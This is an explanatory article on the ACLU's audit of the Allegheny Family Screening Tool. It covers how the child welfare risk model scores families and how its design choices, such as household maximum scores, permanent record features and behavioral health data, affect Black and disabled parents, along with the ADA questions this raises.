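# The ACLU's audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

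## What does the screening tool do, and how did the ACLU audit it?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county has about 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. When a report comes in, the software gathers county records on the family, estimates how likely each child is to enter foster care within two years, and shows staff either a risk score from 1 to 20 or a label such as "high risk". The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) began using it in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call it the first automated predictive risk model to aid decisions in child protection. Two of them, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan,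 helped build the tool.

In 2023 data scientists and lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published an audit of the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions. They argued that seemingly technical design choices, such as which records to use and how to combine siblings' scores, act as public policy, and that this policy places a heavier burden on Black families and people with disabilities.

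### From the hotline call to the decision

Suppose a teacher phones because a nine-year-old pupil keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. The call reaches the county directly or through ChildLine, the state's hotline. State staff put the report into one of two legal classes. A child protective services (CPS) report alleges abuse or severe neglect, and the county must begin investigating it within 24 hours, according to the developers' 2017 methodology report, part of Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). A general protective services (GPS) report alleges something less acute, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and county staff decide whether to investigate. The teacher's call would probably be classed as a GPS report.

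Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that about 82 percent of referrals since the county began using the tool have been GPS referrals. (A referral is a report to the hotline and may involve several children and adults.) The software also scores CPS referrals, but staff use the score only for GPS ones. About 9 percent of GPS referrals in the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues analyzed included an allegation of physical maltreatment, so the GPS class is not purely neglect.

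The hotline worker, or screener, takes down the teacher's account and identifies the people around the child: siblings, parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults at the address. The screener then looks them up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that it held more than 640 million records on about a million people, from 29 program areas. Screeners could read these records before the tool existed. But a case can involve hundreds of data elements, too many for a worker to use systematically, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The county also had no way to ensure that two screeners gave the same fact the same weight.

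The screener rates the case for risk and safety, runs the AFST and makes a recommendation. A supervisor then decides whether to screen the referral in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes the referral, perhaps with advice about other services. Sometimes a worker visits the family before the decision, for instance when the allegations concern a child of three or younger. County staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day.

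After a screen-in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. The agency may then open a case for services. In severe cases, a court orders a removal, which places the child in foster care. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, which matters for the model's design because the event it predicts depends on their decisions and a judge's.

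### How the model turns records into a score

The second version of the tool matters most for the audit. To build it, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, started with 82,211 records for April 2010 to July 2014, each covering one child on one referral, and kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. The model therefore estimates the chance that a child will be removed if the county investigates, which is not quite what a screener has to judge.

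Each record contains candidate variables such as the child's age, the number of referrals in the past 90 or 365 days, the number of months a parent spent in the county jail in the last year, and whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth. The model does not use race as an input. Some variables are "ever-in" features, which record whether a person has ever appeared in a given database, such as the jail's. The first version of the tool drew on more than 800 candidate variables. Vaithianathan and colleagues count 451 for the second version, although the files the county later gave the ACLU contained roughly 800.

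The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each variable $x_j$ by a weight $\beta_j$, adds the results, and squeezes the sum into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

With hundreds of overlapping variables, ordinary fitting picks up chance patterns in the data. The developers used LASSO, a method that chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes after subtracting a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$, for their total size. The penalty sets the weights of weak variables to exactly zero, which removes them from the model, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more. The final model kept 126 variables. The developers fitted it on 70 percent of the records and kept the other 30 percent for testing, with all the children on a referral in the same group.

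Screeners see a score from 1 to 20 rather than $p$. To set the scores, the developers ranked the probabilities in their test data and divided the ranking into twenty equal parts, each covering five percent of the child records. A 20 means that the child's estimated chance of removal would have been in the top five percent of those records, which date from 2010 to 2014. In the second version's test data, about 55 percent of referrals on which a child scored 20 led to a placement within two years. The ACLU team, citing an earlier analysis, says that fewer than half of top-scoring children were removed.

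The software scores every child on the referral, but the screener sees one result for all of them, which depends on the highest score. The high-risk protocol applies when any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. If the hungry nine-year-old scores 9 and a fourteen-year-old brother scores 18, the family meets it. The screen then shows the high-risk label instead of a number, and the referral goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides the default. The low-risk protocol applies when no child scores above 12 and every child is at least seven, and its default is to screen the referral out. For all other referrals, there is no protocol, and the screener sees the number on a bar running from green to red and has full discretion.

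These rules have changed over time. The county introduced the low-risk protocol in late 2018, and at first it required scores of 10 or less and children of at least 12. It then covered about 4 percent of referrals, compared with 24 percent for the high-risk protocol. Supervisors may overrule both defaults, and Allegheny County DHS wrote in its April 2024 summary of research on the tool that they regularly do so.

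### What "accurate" means here

Both the developers and the auditors measure the model by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who entered foster care above a randomly chosen child who did not. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5. For example, if two children who entered foster care scored 19 and 12, and four who did not scored 18, 14, 10 and 5, there would be eight pairs to compare. The 19 is higher than all four of the other children's scores and the 12 is higher than two, so the model orders six of the eight pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.75.

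Calculating the false positive rate requires a threshold. If the county flags every child who scores 18 or above, it flags one of the four children who stayed home, a rate of 25 percent. Moving the threshold changes the false positive rate but not the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Vaithianathan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.760 for the second version. Two more complex methods, random forests and XGBoost, did about as well, and the developers preferred LASSO partly because a simple list of weights is easier to check and maintain. They had published AUCs of 0.769 to 0.783 for the first version, but later conceded that these were too high because siblings had been split between the training and test data.

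In the test data, about 24 percent of referrals received the high-risk label. Between 43 and 48 percent of those ended in a child's placement in foster care within two years (the developers' text and table differ). The labeled referrals that ended in a placement made up a little over half of all referrals that did. These figures imply a false positive rate of 16 to 18 percent, and that at least half of the families with the label had no child placed in foster care in that time.

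All of these accuracy results concern predicting removal, but the county has not always described the tool that way. Allegheny County DHS writes on its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". In its April 2024 summary, the county wrote that the model estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. The second description is accurate. A child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and an agency can remove a child whom another agency would have left at home.

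In 2017 the developers called placement a proxy and explained that deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model. They also granted that critics had a valid concern that such models might predict what institutions do rather than what happens to children. As a check, they linked the scores to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Children on referrals with the second version's high-risk label had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury. The developers used cancer as a placebo, since neglect should not cause it. The link with cancer was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level across all children, but it was among non-Black children, with an odds ratio of 1.68. The hospital data thus support some connection between score and harm, but the model still predicts removal rather than harm.

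### Which version is in use

| Version | In use | What it predicts | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal, and a new referral after a screen-out | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health, public benefits, neighborhood poverty |
| V2 | From late 2018 | Removal only | As V1, but without public benefits and most behavioral health data; adds birth records and the current allegations |
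| V2.1 (the auditors' name) | July 2021 | Removal only | As V2, with updated weights |
| V3 | From July 2019 (developers) or after July 2021 (auditors) | Removal only | Child welfare, courts and jail, birth records; also behavioral health diagnoses, according to the auditors |

V1 combined two models and showed the screener the higher of their scores. The developers dropped the model that predicted new referrals because a high score could reflect a custody dispute with many calls, and because referrals are the most racially disproportionate step in the process. V2 also lost the public benefits records and most of the behavioral health fields (records of publicly funded mental health and substance use services) because the county's record systems changed, not because of objections to the data.

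V3 appears to be the current version. Rittenhouse and colleagues call it the most recent in their 2026 article, though they had already used the same phrase in their April 2024 draft. They say V3 was in use from July 2019, but the ACLU team received weights in July 2021 for a model it calls V2.1, and it uses "V3" for a later one. Either one of these dates is wrong or the two groups use "V3" for different models. If the labels differ, the audited model may be closer to today's than the label V2.1 would imply.

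### The audit

The developers' 2017 report describes how they cut more than 800 variables to 112 for V1. They fitted a probit model, a close relative of logistic regression, and dropped every variable with a t-ratio below 1.6. (The t-ratio is an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, so a value near zero suggests noise.) They then refitted the model on 50 random samples and kept the variables with t-ratios above 2.2. In a footnote they called this second threshold "rather arbitrary" and said it came from "trial and error", nearly the same words they had used about the first.

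The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* opens with that footnote. The auditors argue that a slightly different threshold could have decided whether a parent's diagnosis or past eligibility for public benefits affected the family's chance of an investigation. If a county official had openly proposed such a rule, people could have contested it. The auditors draw on the scholars Mulligan and Bamberger, who argue that when agencies buy algorithms, they hand policymaking to the developers, whose choices then escape the legal rule against "arbitrary and capricious" agency action.

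The footnote is weaker evidence about the audited model than its prominence suggests. It concerns V1, and LASSO had replaced those thresholds by V2. The developers had also tried other cut-offs before settling on theirs. But someone still has to set the penalty in LASSO. The developers chose the largest penalty that gave an AUC within one standard error of the best. That is a common convention, and a different one would probably have kept more variables with about the same accuracy. So a milder version of the auditors' point still holds: several models would have performed about equally well, and the developers chose among them by statistical convention.

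The audit has nine authors: Marissa Gerchick, Tobi Jegede, Tarak Shah, Ana Gutiérrez, Sophie Beiers, Noam Shemtov, Kath Xu, Anjana Samant and Aaron Horowitz. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues presented it in June 2023 in Chicago at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They had asked the county for data, and by July 2021 they had received

- de-identified child records for referrals from 2010 to 2014, with the county's own division into training and test sets;
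- the weights for V1, V2 and the model then in use, which they named V2.1;
- three months of production data from early 2021, that is, records from the tool's actual operation.

They also obtained the weights and design information for V3.

The auditors looked for racial disparities in the input variables, read the county's documents to trace how the protocols came about, and recomputed the tool's performance under six combinations of scoring method and outcome, comparing, for example, each child's own score with the household maximum. They also retrained the model without certain groups of variables to see how much accuracy it lost. Besides AUC and false positive rates, they used the cross-AUC, which compares removed children from one racial group with children from another who were not removed. They organized the findings around three values they saw in the design: treating families as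 risky by association, preferring more data to less, and marking people permanently.

The county helped with the audit, but the auditors had no training or production data for V1 or V3, so nearly all their results concern V2.1. Their file included a few thousand records that the developers had not used for V2 and was missing a small number that the developers had used. The auditors' baseline model reached an AUC of 0.739, below the published 0.760. They asked the county for comment in January and again in February 2023 but had received no reply by publication.

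The age of the records matters more, because the 2010–2014 referrals predate the tool. When the auditors apply a protocol to them, the result shows what the tool would have recommended, not what screeners did with its advice. The test set also contains only referrals that staff had already chosen to investigate, so its figures may not hold for the mix of families in a current week's calls.

The auditors declined to say whether the tool is "fair" or to propose how the county should have built it. They used the developers' own measures to show how much the results depend on the tool's design, while doubting that those measures capture what matters. One reason for their doubt is a feedback loop: the tool influences who gets investigated, investigation can lead to removal, and removal is the outcome that determines whether the tool's prediction counts as correct. This loop is a problem for any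 model trained on recent records, but it should have little effect on the audit's data, because the developers stopped observing outcomes on July 31, 2016, just before the tool went live.

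## How do the tool's design choices affect Black families?

### One score for several children

The ACLU team first criticizes the use of a single result for a whole family. It gives the example of an invented family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The youngest is the alleged victim, the child the county lists as the subject of the report. The county could show the screener all three scores, only the alleged victim's 5, which is near the green end of the bar, or only the highest score, 18. Under the current rules, the family meets the high-risk protocol, so the screener sees only that label. The 15-year-old's score therefore determines the recommendation, even though the report is about the 5-year-old.

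There are some arguments for the rule. County staff already had to assess every child on a referral before the tool existed. The county has called its choice of which child to list as the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary", so showing only that child's score could hide a sibling in greater danger. Staff also make one decision for the whole household, so if the software does not combine the three scores, the screener has to. And if the model's estimates are right, the maximum does not exaggerate the family's risk, in the sense that the chance of at least one of the three children entering foster care is no lower than the chance for the highest-scoring child.

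It does change what a score means. The developers set the scale by ranking children, so 15 percent of child records score 18 or more. Suppose that every child has a 15 percent chance of such a score and that siblings' scores are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ children reaches 18 is then

$$1-0.85^{n}$$

which gives 15 percent for an only child, 28 percent for two children and 39 percent for three. These figures are only an illustration, because siblings are not independent. They usually share parents, an address and a history of referrals, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If siblings always had identical scores, the figure would stay at 15 percent however many there were. The real effect should lie somewhere between. In the developers' test data about 24 percent of referrals received the high-risk label, and Rittenhouse and colleagues count an average of 2.4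 children on the GPS referrals that staff investigated.

A screener who reads 18 as "among the riskiest 15 percent of families" is mistaken, because the tool ranks children rather than households. The county could correct this by ranking households and dividing that ranking into twenty equal parts. Fewer families would then score 18 or more, but the order of the families would stay the same.

### The gap between Black and other households

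When the auditors gave each child in the test data a separate score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. With one score per household, scores went up for everyone, but more for Black households. Black households were more likely than others to score above 10, and the difference was severe at 20. Under the protocols, 33 percent of Black households would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20 percent of other households. (The auditors count a household as Black if the county's data list at least one person on the referral as Black, which is also how the county counts.)

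Family size may well explain part of the gap in scores between Black households and others, but it cannot explain all of it. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals involving Black children tend to include more children, and more young ones. Larger households are also more likely to meet the definition of a Black household, since each extra person on a referral could satisfy it. But the auditors found that Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

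The model also does not use race directly. Vaithianathan and colleagues published a list of V2's variables, and race is not among them. A web page by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, wrongly lists race among the factors behind the score. The gap must come from other variables whose values differ between Black and non-Black families.

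The 33 and 20 percent figures come from referrals that predate the tool, so in their plain-language summary of the audit, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues write only that the scoring method "could have" created unequal outcomes. Staff can override the tool, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in actual screening decisions narrowed after its introduction.

### Testing children, labeling households

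The developers calculated the AUC by treating each child as a separate case, but screeners get one result per household. To see how much this mismatch matters, the auditors compared six "policies", each pairing a score with an outcome. The score could be the child's own, the highest in the household, the alleged victim's or the protocol label. The outcome could be the removal of that child or of any child on the referral.

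The invented family shows why the pairing matters. Suppose that only the fifteen-year-old enters foster care, and that a score of 18 or more counts as a flag. Four possible pairings give these results:

| Score | Outcome | Result for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Each child's own | That child's removal | One correct flag, two children correctly left unflagged |
| Household maximum | That child's removal | One correct flag, two false positives |
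| Household maximum | Any child's removal | One correct flag |
| Alleged victim's | Any child's removal | One missed removal |

The model and the family are the same in every row. In the audit, the tool often had its highest AUC and lowest false positive rate when the auditors paired individual scores with individual outcomes, as the developers had. With pairings closer to actual use, the auditors "sometimes" found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences. The developers' AUC figures and racial comparisons are for individual children, though their 2019 report also gives placement rates for whole referrals with the high-risk label.

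Those comparisons included a separate AUC for each group: 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for non-Black children. Each figure comes from ranking children only against others in the same group, whereas the county applies one scale to everybody. The auditors therefore added the cross-AUC, a measure that Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proposed in 2019. One version of it is

$$\text{xAUC}_{N,B}=P\left(S^{1}_{N}>S^{0}_{B}\right)$$

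where $S^{1}_{N}$ is the score of a randomly chosen non-Black child who entered foster care and $S^{0}_{B}$ is the score of a randomly chosen Black child who did not. The other version swaps the groups.

In a hypothetical example, one Black child scores 19 and enters foster care, and another scores 15 and stays home. One non-Black child scores 14 and enters foster care, and another scores 8 and stays home. The ranking within each group is perfect, so both AUCs are 1. Across the groups, the ranking fails in one direction, because the Black child who stayed home scores higher than the non-Black child who entered foster care. The auditors report that the cross-AUC, which compares children across groups, suggested significantly worse performance for Black people under all six policies.

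Cross-AUC can differ between groups even when the scores are accurate. If Black children enter foster care more often, accurate estimates will be higher for them on average, including for many who stay home, which makes comparisons across groups uneven. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, before the tool was introduced, referrals involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely than those involving White children to lead to a removal within three months, after adjustment for the type of allegation, the number of children and other features of the referral.

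Vaithianathan and colleagues instead tested whether the high-risk label meant the same for Black and non-Black children. Black children with the label were 3.10 times as likely to enter foster care as Black children without it, and for non-Black children the ratio was 3.20. The developers also saw slight signs that non-Black children's scores were too high compared with Black children's. These findings are compatible with the auditors' result, because a label can mean the same for two groups even when far more families in one of them receive it.

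Both tests treat removal as the ground truth, so neither will detect it if the county removes Black children more readily than others in the same danger. The developers' hospital data offer a partial check, and they favor the auditors' suspicion without settling it. Among non-Black children, those on high-risk referrals had 1.89 times the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury. Among Black children, the odds ratio was 1.41, and the high-risk label was also more weakly linked to abusive injuries (1.23 against 1.60). The label was therefore a poorer guide to injury for Black children, as one would expect if their scores partly reflected something besides danger. But the non-Black figures may be too high, because in that group the label was also associated with more visits for cancer, which the developers used as a placebo.

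The auditors referred readers to a "forthcoming extended analysis" for details of the six policies and the household-size comparison, but it appears never to have been published. HRDAG's list of publications from the project contains the conference paper, the ACLU's web version and a December 2023 magazine article, *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk* by Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, but no extended analysis. Without it, it is hard to tell how much of the 13-point gap would remain between households of equal size.

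### Probation, jail and benefits records

County databases cover some families much more thoroughly than others. The auditors counted the households in the 2010–2014 data in which at least one person had ever appeared in each of three kinds of record:

| Record | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

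The relative difference is largest for juvenile probation, where Black households are three times as likely to have a record and make up 69 percent of all households with one. Among the children themselves, Black alleged victims were almost three times as likely as white ones to be, or to have been, on juvenile probation. Gerchick and colleagues attribute such differences to biased policing and courts. They cite a study that found Black girls in the county were ten times as likely as white girls to end up in the juvenile justice system, and Black boys seven times as likely as white boys.

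In the benefits figures, "eligible" means enrolled, for example in the state's Medicaid program, whether or not the person used the benefits. V2 does not use these records, so the 97 and 80 percent figures describe the county's files and an earlier model. They cannot explain the high-risk labels that the auditors calculated with V2.1. Even in a model that used them, a record shared by four in five of the other households would do little to distinguish one family from another.

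Probation and jail records enter V2 in two forms. Variables that cover a limited period, such as a parent's months in jail over the past year, return to zero when that period has passed. An "ever-in" feature stays at 1 once it is set to 1. It has the same value for a father who spent a night in the county jail fifteen years ago as for one who left last month, and it counts a dropped charge the same as a conviction. If the feature has a positive weight $\beta$, it multiplies the estimated odds of removal by $e^{\beta}$ on every future referral. A hypothetical weight of 0.3 would raise the estimated odds by 35 percent for as long as the county keeps the record.

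The auditors discuss this as a problem of recourse, meaning a person's ability to learn about an automated judgment, challenge it and change it. A parent cannot undo a past stay in jail. Many families do not know the tool exists, so they are unlikely to ask whether the record is correct. Screeners would struggle to ask on their behalf, because the software does not show the values behind a score and screeners have to guess what raised it.

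A family's score can still change as referrals drop out of the recent counts and children grow older. The permanent jail features in V2 are also narrower than the 65 percent suggests. The developers' list has one for the alleged perpetrator and one for the child but no separate one for parents, so a parent's old jail record counts permanently only if the county lists that parent as the alleged perpetrator. The permanent juvenile probation features cover parents as well. But V2 also includes permanent facts that the auditors do not count as "ever-in" features, including whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth, how much schooling the mother had by then and whether she smoked before the pregnancy.

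Permanent features and household scoring reinforce each other. A referral that lists more people is more likely to include someone with a record, and the auditors found this to be especially true of Black households. Even if the record raises only one child's score, the maximum rule can place the whole family under the high-risk protocol.

### Would a model without these records do as well?

The auditors repeated the developers' LASSO procedure without certain groups of variables and tested the new models on the same held-out records. Removing either the juvenile probation data or the "ever-in" features lowered the AUC from the baseline's 0.739 to 0.737, which means the model would put about two fewer pairs of children in every 1,000 in the right order. Removing the behavioral health data, or all three groups at once, also lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. For comparison, the 95 percent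 confidence interval around the developers' own AUC extends about 0.012 in each direction.

The loss can be this small because the variables overlap. When one is removed, LASSO can shift weight to others that carry much of the same information. Without the permanent jail record, for example, the model can still use the number of months in jail over the past three years or earlier referrals to the hotline.

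The auditors draw on the idea of model multiplicity, which means that several models can be equally accurate at one task while using different variables or methods. Choosing between them requires a reason other than accuracy. The auditors conclude that whether to use juvenile probation records is "fundamentally a policy choice".

The developers' own tests support the ACLU's auditors. LASSO, random forests and XGBoost had similar AUCs, between 0.758 and 0.763, but gave the high-risk label to different families and to different shares of referrals, from 23.8 percent with LASSO to 26.2 percent with XGBoost. With XGBoost, the label was associated with 2.54 times the risk of placement for Black children and 3.33 times for non-Black children, a much wider difference than with LASSO. In the appendix of a technical report, Vaithianathan and colleagues list similar accuracy for both groups among the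 factors they considered when choosing a method. They were weighing racial equality against other aims, which is a policy judgment.

But an important change can leave the AUC nearly the same. AUC gives the same weight to a mistake at the bottom of the ranking as to one at the top, while the county's default applies only to scores of 18 and above. For example, if two of six children will enter foster care, one model might rank those two first and fourth, and another might rank them second and third. There are eight ways to pair a child who will enter foster care with one who won't, and each model orders six of those pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. If the county investigates only the top-ranked child, only the first model's ranking leads it to a child who will enter foster care.

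Two of the auditors, Marissa Gerchick and Aaron Horowitz, also co-wrote *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), which argues that comparing models by AUC leaves the effects on protected groups unaddressed and hides choices that belong to policymakers. That criticism applies to the retraining test too. A more direct test would count, separately for Black and non-Black children, how many of those who later entered foster care score 18 or more under each model.

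The auditors examined how removing certain data would change who was labeled high risk. Without the probation data, the share of families with a juvenile probation history who were labeled high risk fell by more than 10 percent. Among referrals with five or more people, the baseline model would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of the others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the "ever-in" features, the gap was 15.6 points.

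About nine-tenths of the gap therefore remained. Gerchick and colleagues write that the tool could have been built in ways that "may have had a less discriminatory impact" with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The retraining results support this, but the improvement is small for the "ever-in" features. The rest of the gap must come from the variables still in the model, which in V2 include earlier referrals, neighborhood poverty and the circumstances of the child's birth, and from the rule that combines several children's scores into one. A county that wanted to close the gap would have to change some of those as well, and accuracy might then fall by more than 0.002.

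## How does the tool treat disability, and what did the Justice Department examine?

### Behavioral health records as inputs

The model has no input called "disability". It does use behavioral health records, and many of the conditions behind those records count as disabilities under federal law. The ACLU team found three such inputs with a weight other than zero in V2.1:

- whether the alleged victim has any behavioral health history in the county's database;
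- whether the alleged perpetrator has any;
- for a parent with such a history, the number of days since the parent last used a service.

The two yes-or-no inputs never expire, so they work like the "ever-in" features for jail and probation, although the auditors did not put them in that group. The perpetrator is only alleged at this stage, so the record can raise a score before anyone has investigated the report.

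V1 and V3 contain more detail and, according to the auditors, both use recorded diagnoses of mental and behavioral disorders that have been considered disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The Associated Press (AP) article *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* (Ho and Burke, 2023) names schizophrenia and mood disorders as examples.

V2 lacked the diagnoses because their categories had changed. Vaithianathan and colleagues planned to restore the information by recording the type and severity of past services and marking whether a person had received any earlier service under each diagnostic category. If V3 follows that plan, it may distinguish mild conditions from severe ones better than V2.1 does, but it would also score disability more directly. The audit's measurements cover only the older, cruder inputs.

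The tool has at times also used Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for disabled people with little income. The auditors suggest that such benefits data could act as a proxy for disability, making disability's total influence larger than the behavioral health weights alone indicate. This concern applies to V1 but not to the audit's main analysis, because V2 dropped the benefits records. It is unclear whether the county still used SSI in 2023. That March, the Associated Press article *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* reported both the county's reasons for counting SSI payments and its statement that it had removed welfare benefits from the model.

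### What a record does to the score

The auditors looked for people whose model inputs were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioral health history. They found several examples, both in the 2010–2014 training data and in the county's live records from early 2021. Scores were 0 to 3 points higher when the alleged perpetrator had such a history.

The model is a fixed formula, so only that input can account for the difference. The size of the difference varies because the software sorts probabilities into twenty bands of unequal width. If the record had a weight of 0.3, it would raise a 10 percent chance of removal to 13 percent and a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. Many children have estimates near 10 percent, so the bands there are narrow, and a child who starts at 10 percent might score two or three points higher. A child who starts at 50 percent may already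 have the maximum score of 20.

Three extra points can change what the screener sees. They could raise a child's score from 15 to 18, the threshold for the high-risk protocol, and a child at 17 would need only one. A rise from 12 to 13 can also mean that a family no longer gets the low-risk default.

The auditors do not give the number of matches, the average difference or the number of families who crossed one of these lines. They also do not compare how often families with and without behavioral health records receive the high-risk label, though they made that comparison for Black and other households. Their test shows that a behavioral health record can raise a score, but how often it changes a recommendation is unknown.

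Retraining the model without the behavioral health data lowered the AUC by less than 0.01, which raised the auditors' concern that the inputs do harm without improving the predictions. The data can be predictive, as the county says, and still add little to the model, because other variables carry much of the same information. For the same reason, dropping the inputs might not lower these families' scores by much. The auditors published a figure for how removing the juvenile probation data would change the affected families' high-risk labels, but they published none for the behavioral health data.

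These data cover only treatment through public agencies. Suppose two mothers have equally severe depression, and one sees a therapist through her employer's insurance while the other goes to a clinic that Medicaid pays for. Only the mother at the clinic is likely to have a behavioral health history in the county's database. The input therefore partly measures poverty, and it misses parents who need treatment but never seek it. The mother at the clinic may have no way to keep her record out of the database, as Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill noted in a 2017 ethical analysis for the county.

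### Is a treatment record evidence of danger?

The county gave AP several reasons for using disability data. It said the data are "predictive of the outcomes" and that it "should come as no surprise" if parents with disabilities also need more support and services. It said it counted SSI partly because children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. It also pointed out that social workers elsewhere consider mental health, and that the algorithm only draws on records county staff can already read.

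The county added that it knew of no concerns about these variables from research groups' past evaluations or community feedback. The ACLU team had asked the county for comment on the audit eight days before Ho and Burke's article appeared, though the county may have meant only completed evaluations.

The weak point in the first argument is that the model predicts removal, and agencies may remove children from disabled parents more readily than from other parents in the same situation. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) is the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that funds child welfare agencies. Its 2025 memo, *Protecting the Rights of Qualified Individuals with Disabilities*, cites research in which a parent's disability was at least part of the reason for removal for 19 percent of children in foster care, and the only reason for 5 percent. If some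 of those removals rested on prejudice, a model trained on similar decisions would correctly learn that disability predicts removal. The developers' hospital comparison does not rule this out, because they compared injuries with the overall score and did not test the behavioral health inputs separately.

A parent's need for help would be a good reason to offer services, but the score informs a decision about whether to investigate. An investigation can lead to services, but it can also end with a child in foster care.

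Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, defended including parents' mental health and substance use in the tool. In an email quoted in *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, an article in the American Bar Association's *ABA Journal*, she wrote that she and her colleagues knew of no risk assessment tool, computerized or manual, that ignores these factors. She also stressed that the score is advisory and only one of many things staff consider.

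Few people would want a screener to ignore a caller's report that a mother is in a psychotic crisis and alone with a baby, but that report describes what is happening now. A worker with a paper checklist can ask whether the parent is in treatment, how severe the condition is and who else is at home. The yes-or-no inputs in V2.1 contain none of this, and the one input with a time element records only how long ago a parent used a service. The general practice of considering mental health is therefore a better defense of considering it in some form than of using these particular variables.

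Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objects to any use of disability data in such a model. She told AP that disabled people are overrepresented in the child welfare system but that there is no evidence they harm their children at higher rates. In her view, the data describe characteristics people cannot change, while a social worker's job is to address behavior. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, raises a legal objection. She told the ABA Journal that the ADA bars state and local governments from using screening tools or eligibility criteria that single out people with disabilities.

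LaLiberte's principle would rule out much more than behavioral health records. The model also uses the parents' ages and the neighborhood's poverty rate, neither of which is conduct. Disability differs from those two because federal law specifically protects disabled people from discrimination by public agencies.

### The question under the ADA

Title II of the ADA covers state and local governments. *Protecting the Rights of Parents and Prospective Parents with Disabilities*, issued by HHS and the Justice Department in August 2015, explains how Title II applies to child welfare agencies and family courts. The county's hotline is therefore not exempt merely because its purpose is to protect children.

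The Title II rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) define disability broadly. The definition includes having a record of an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and the rules treat major depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia as conditions that will easily meet that test. The rules also protect a person who has completed drug rehabilitation and no longer uses illegal drugs, but not someone whose disorder results from current illegal use. The behavioral health indicators in V2.1 don't distinguish between these two groups, and they also cover people whose problems were too slight to count as a disability.

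Powell's argument rests on the rule about eligibility criteria. A public body may not apply criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people from fully and equally enjoying a service, unless it can show that the criteria are necessary to provide the service. If the retrained model ranks children almost as well without the behavioral health data, the county would have trouble arguing that it needs the data.

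The rule is an awkward fit, however, because its drafters had in mind people who want a service and cannot get it, whereas most parents would be glad if the hotline screened them out. A complaint about the tool might do better under a neighboring provision, which forbids "methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating against disabled people. Another provision prohibits a public body from denying someone equal services because of the known disability of someone they are associated with. This provision could matter for a child whose score rises because of an adult's record, though it too concerns the denial of services.

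The county's most likely defense is that a public body may impose legitimate safety requirements if it bases them on actual risks and not on "mere speculation, stereotypes, or generalizations" about disabled people. The county could say that its weights come from thousands of real cases rather than speculation. It could add that the score does not determine a parent's fitness, and that the agency learns about the individual through an investigation. Critics could answer that the weight is a generalization because it is an average over everyone with a record, and that it measures the risk of removal rather than harm. They could also argue that an investigation is itself a burden, and that disabled parents should not face it more often because of a treatment record.

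In 2024 the Justice Department applied Title II to a similar problem that didn't involve an algorithm. It found that Arizona's child welfare agency had delayed returning a young child to a mother with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) because of general worries about her disabilities. The department concluded that those worries were based on stereotypes and speculation, not on her specific actions. This reasoning is similar to LaLiberte's distinction between characteristics and behavior. But the Arizona agency made its decision late in a case, when officials knew the mother and could have assessed her, while a hotline screener has a phone call and a set of records.

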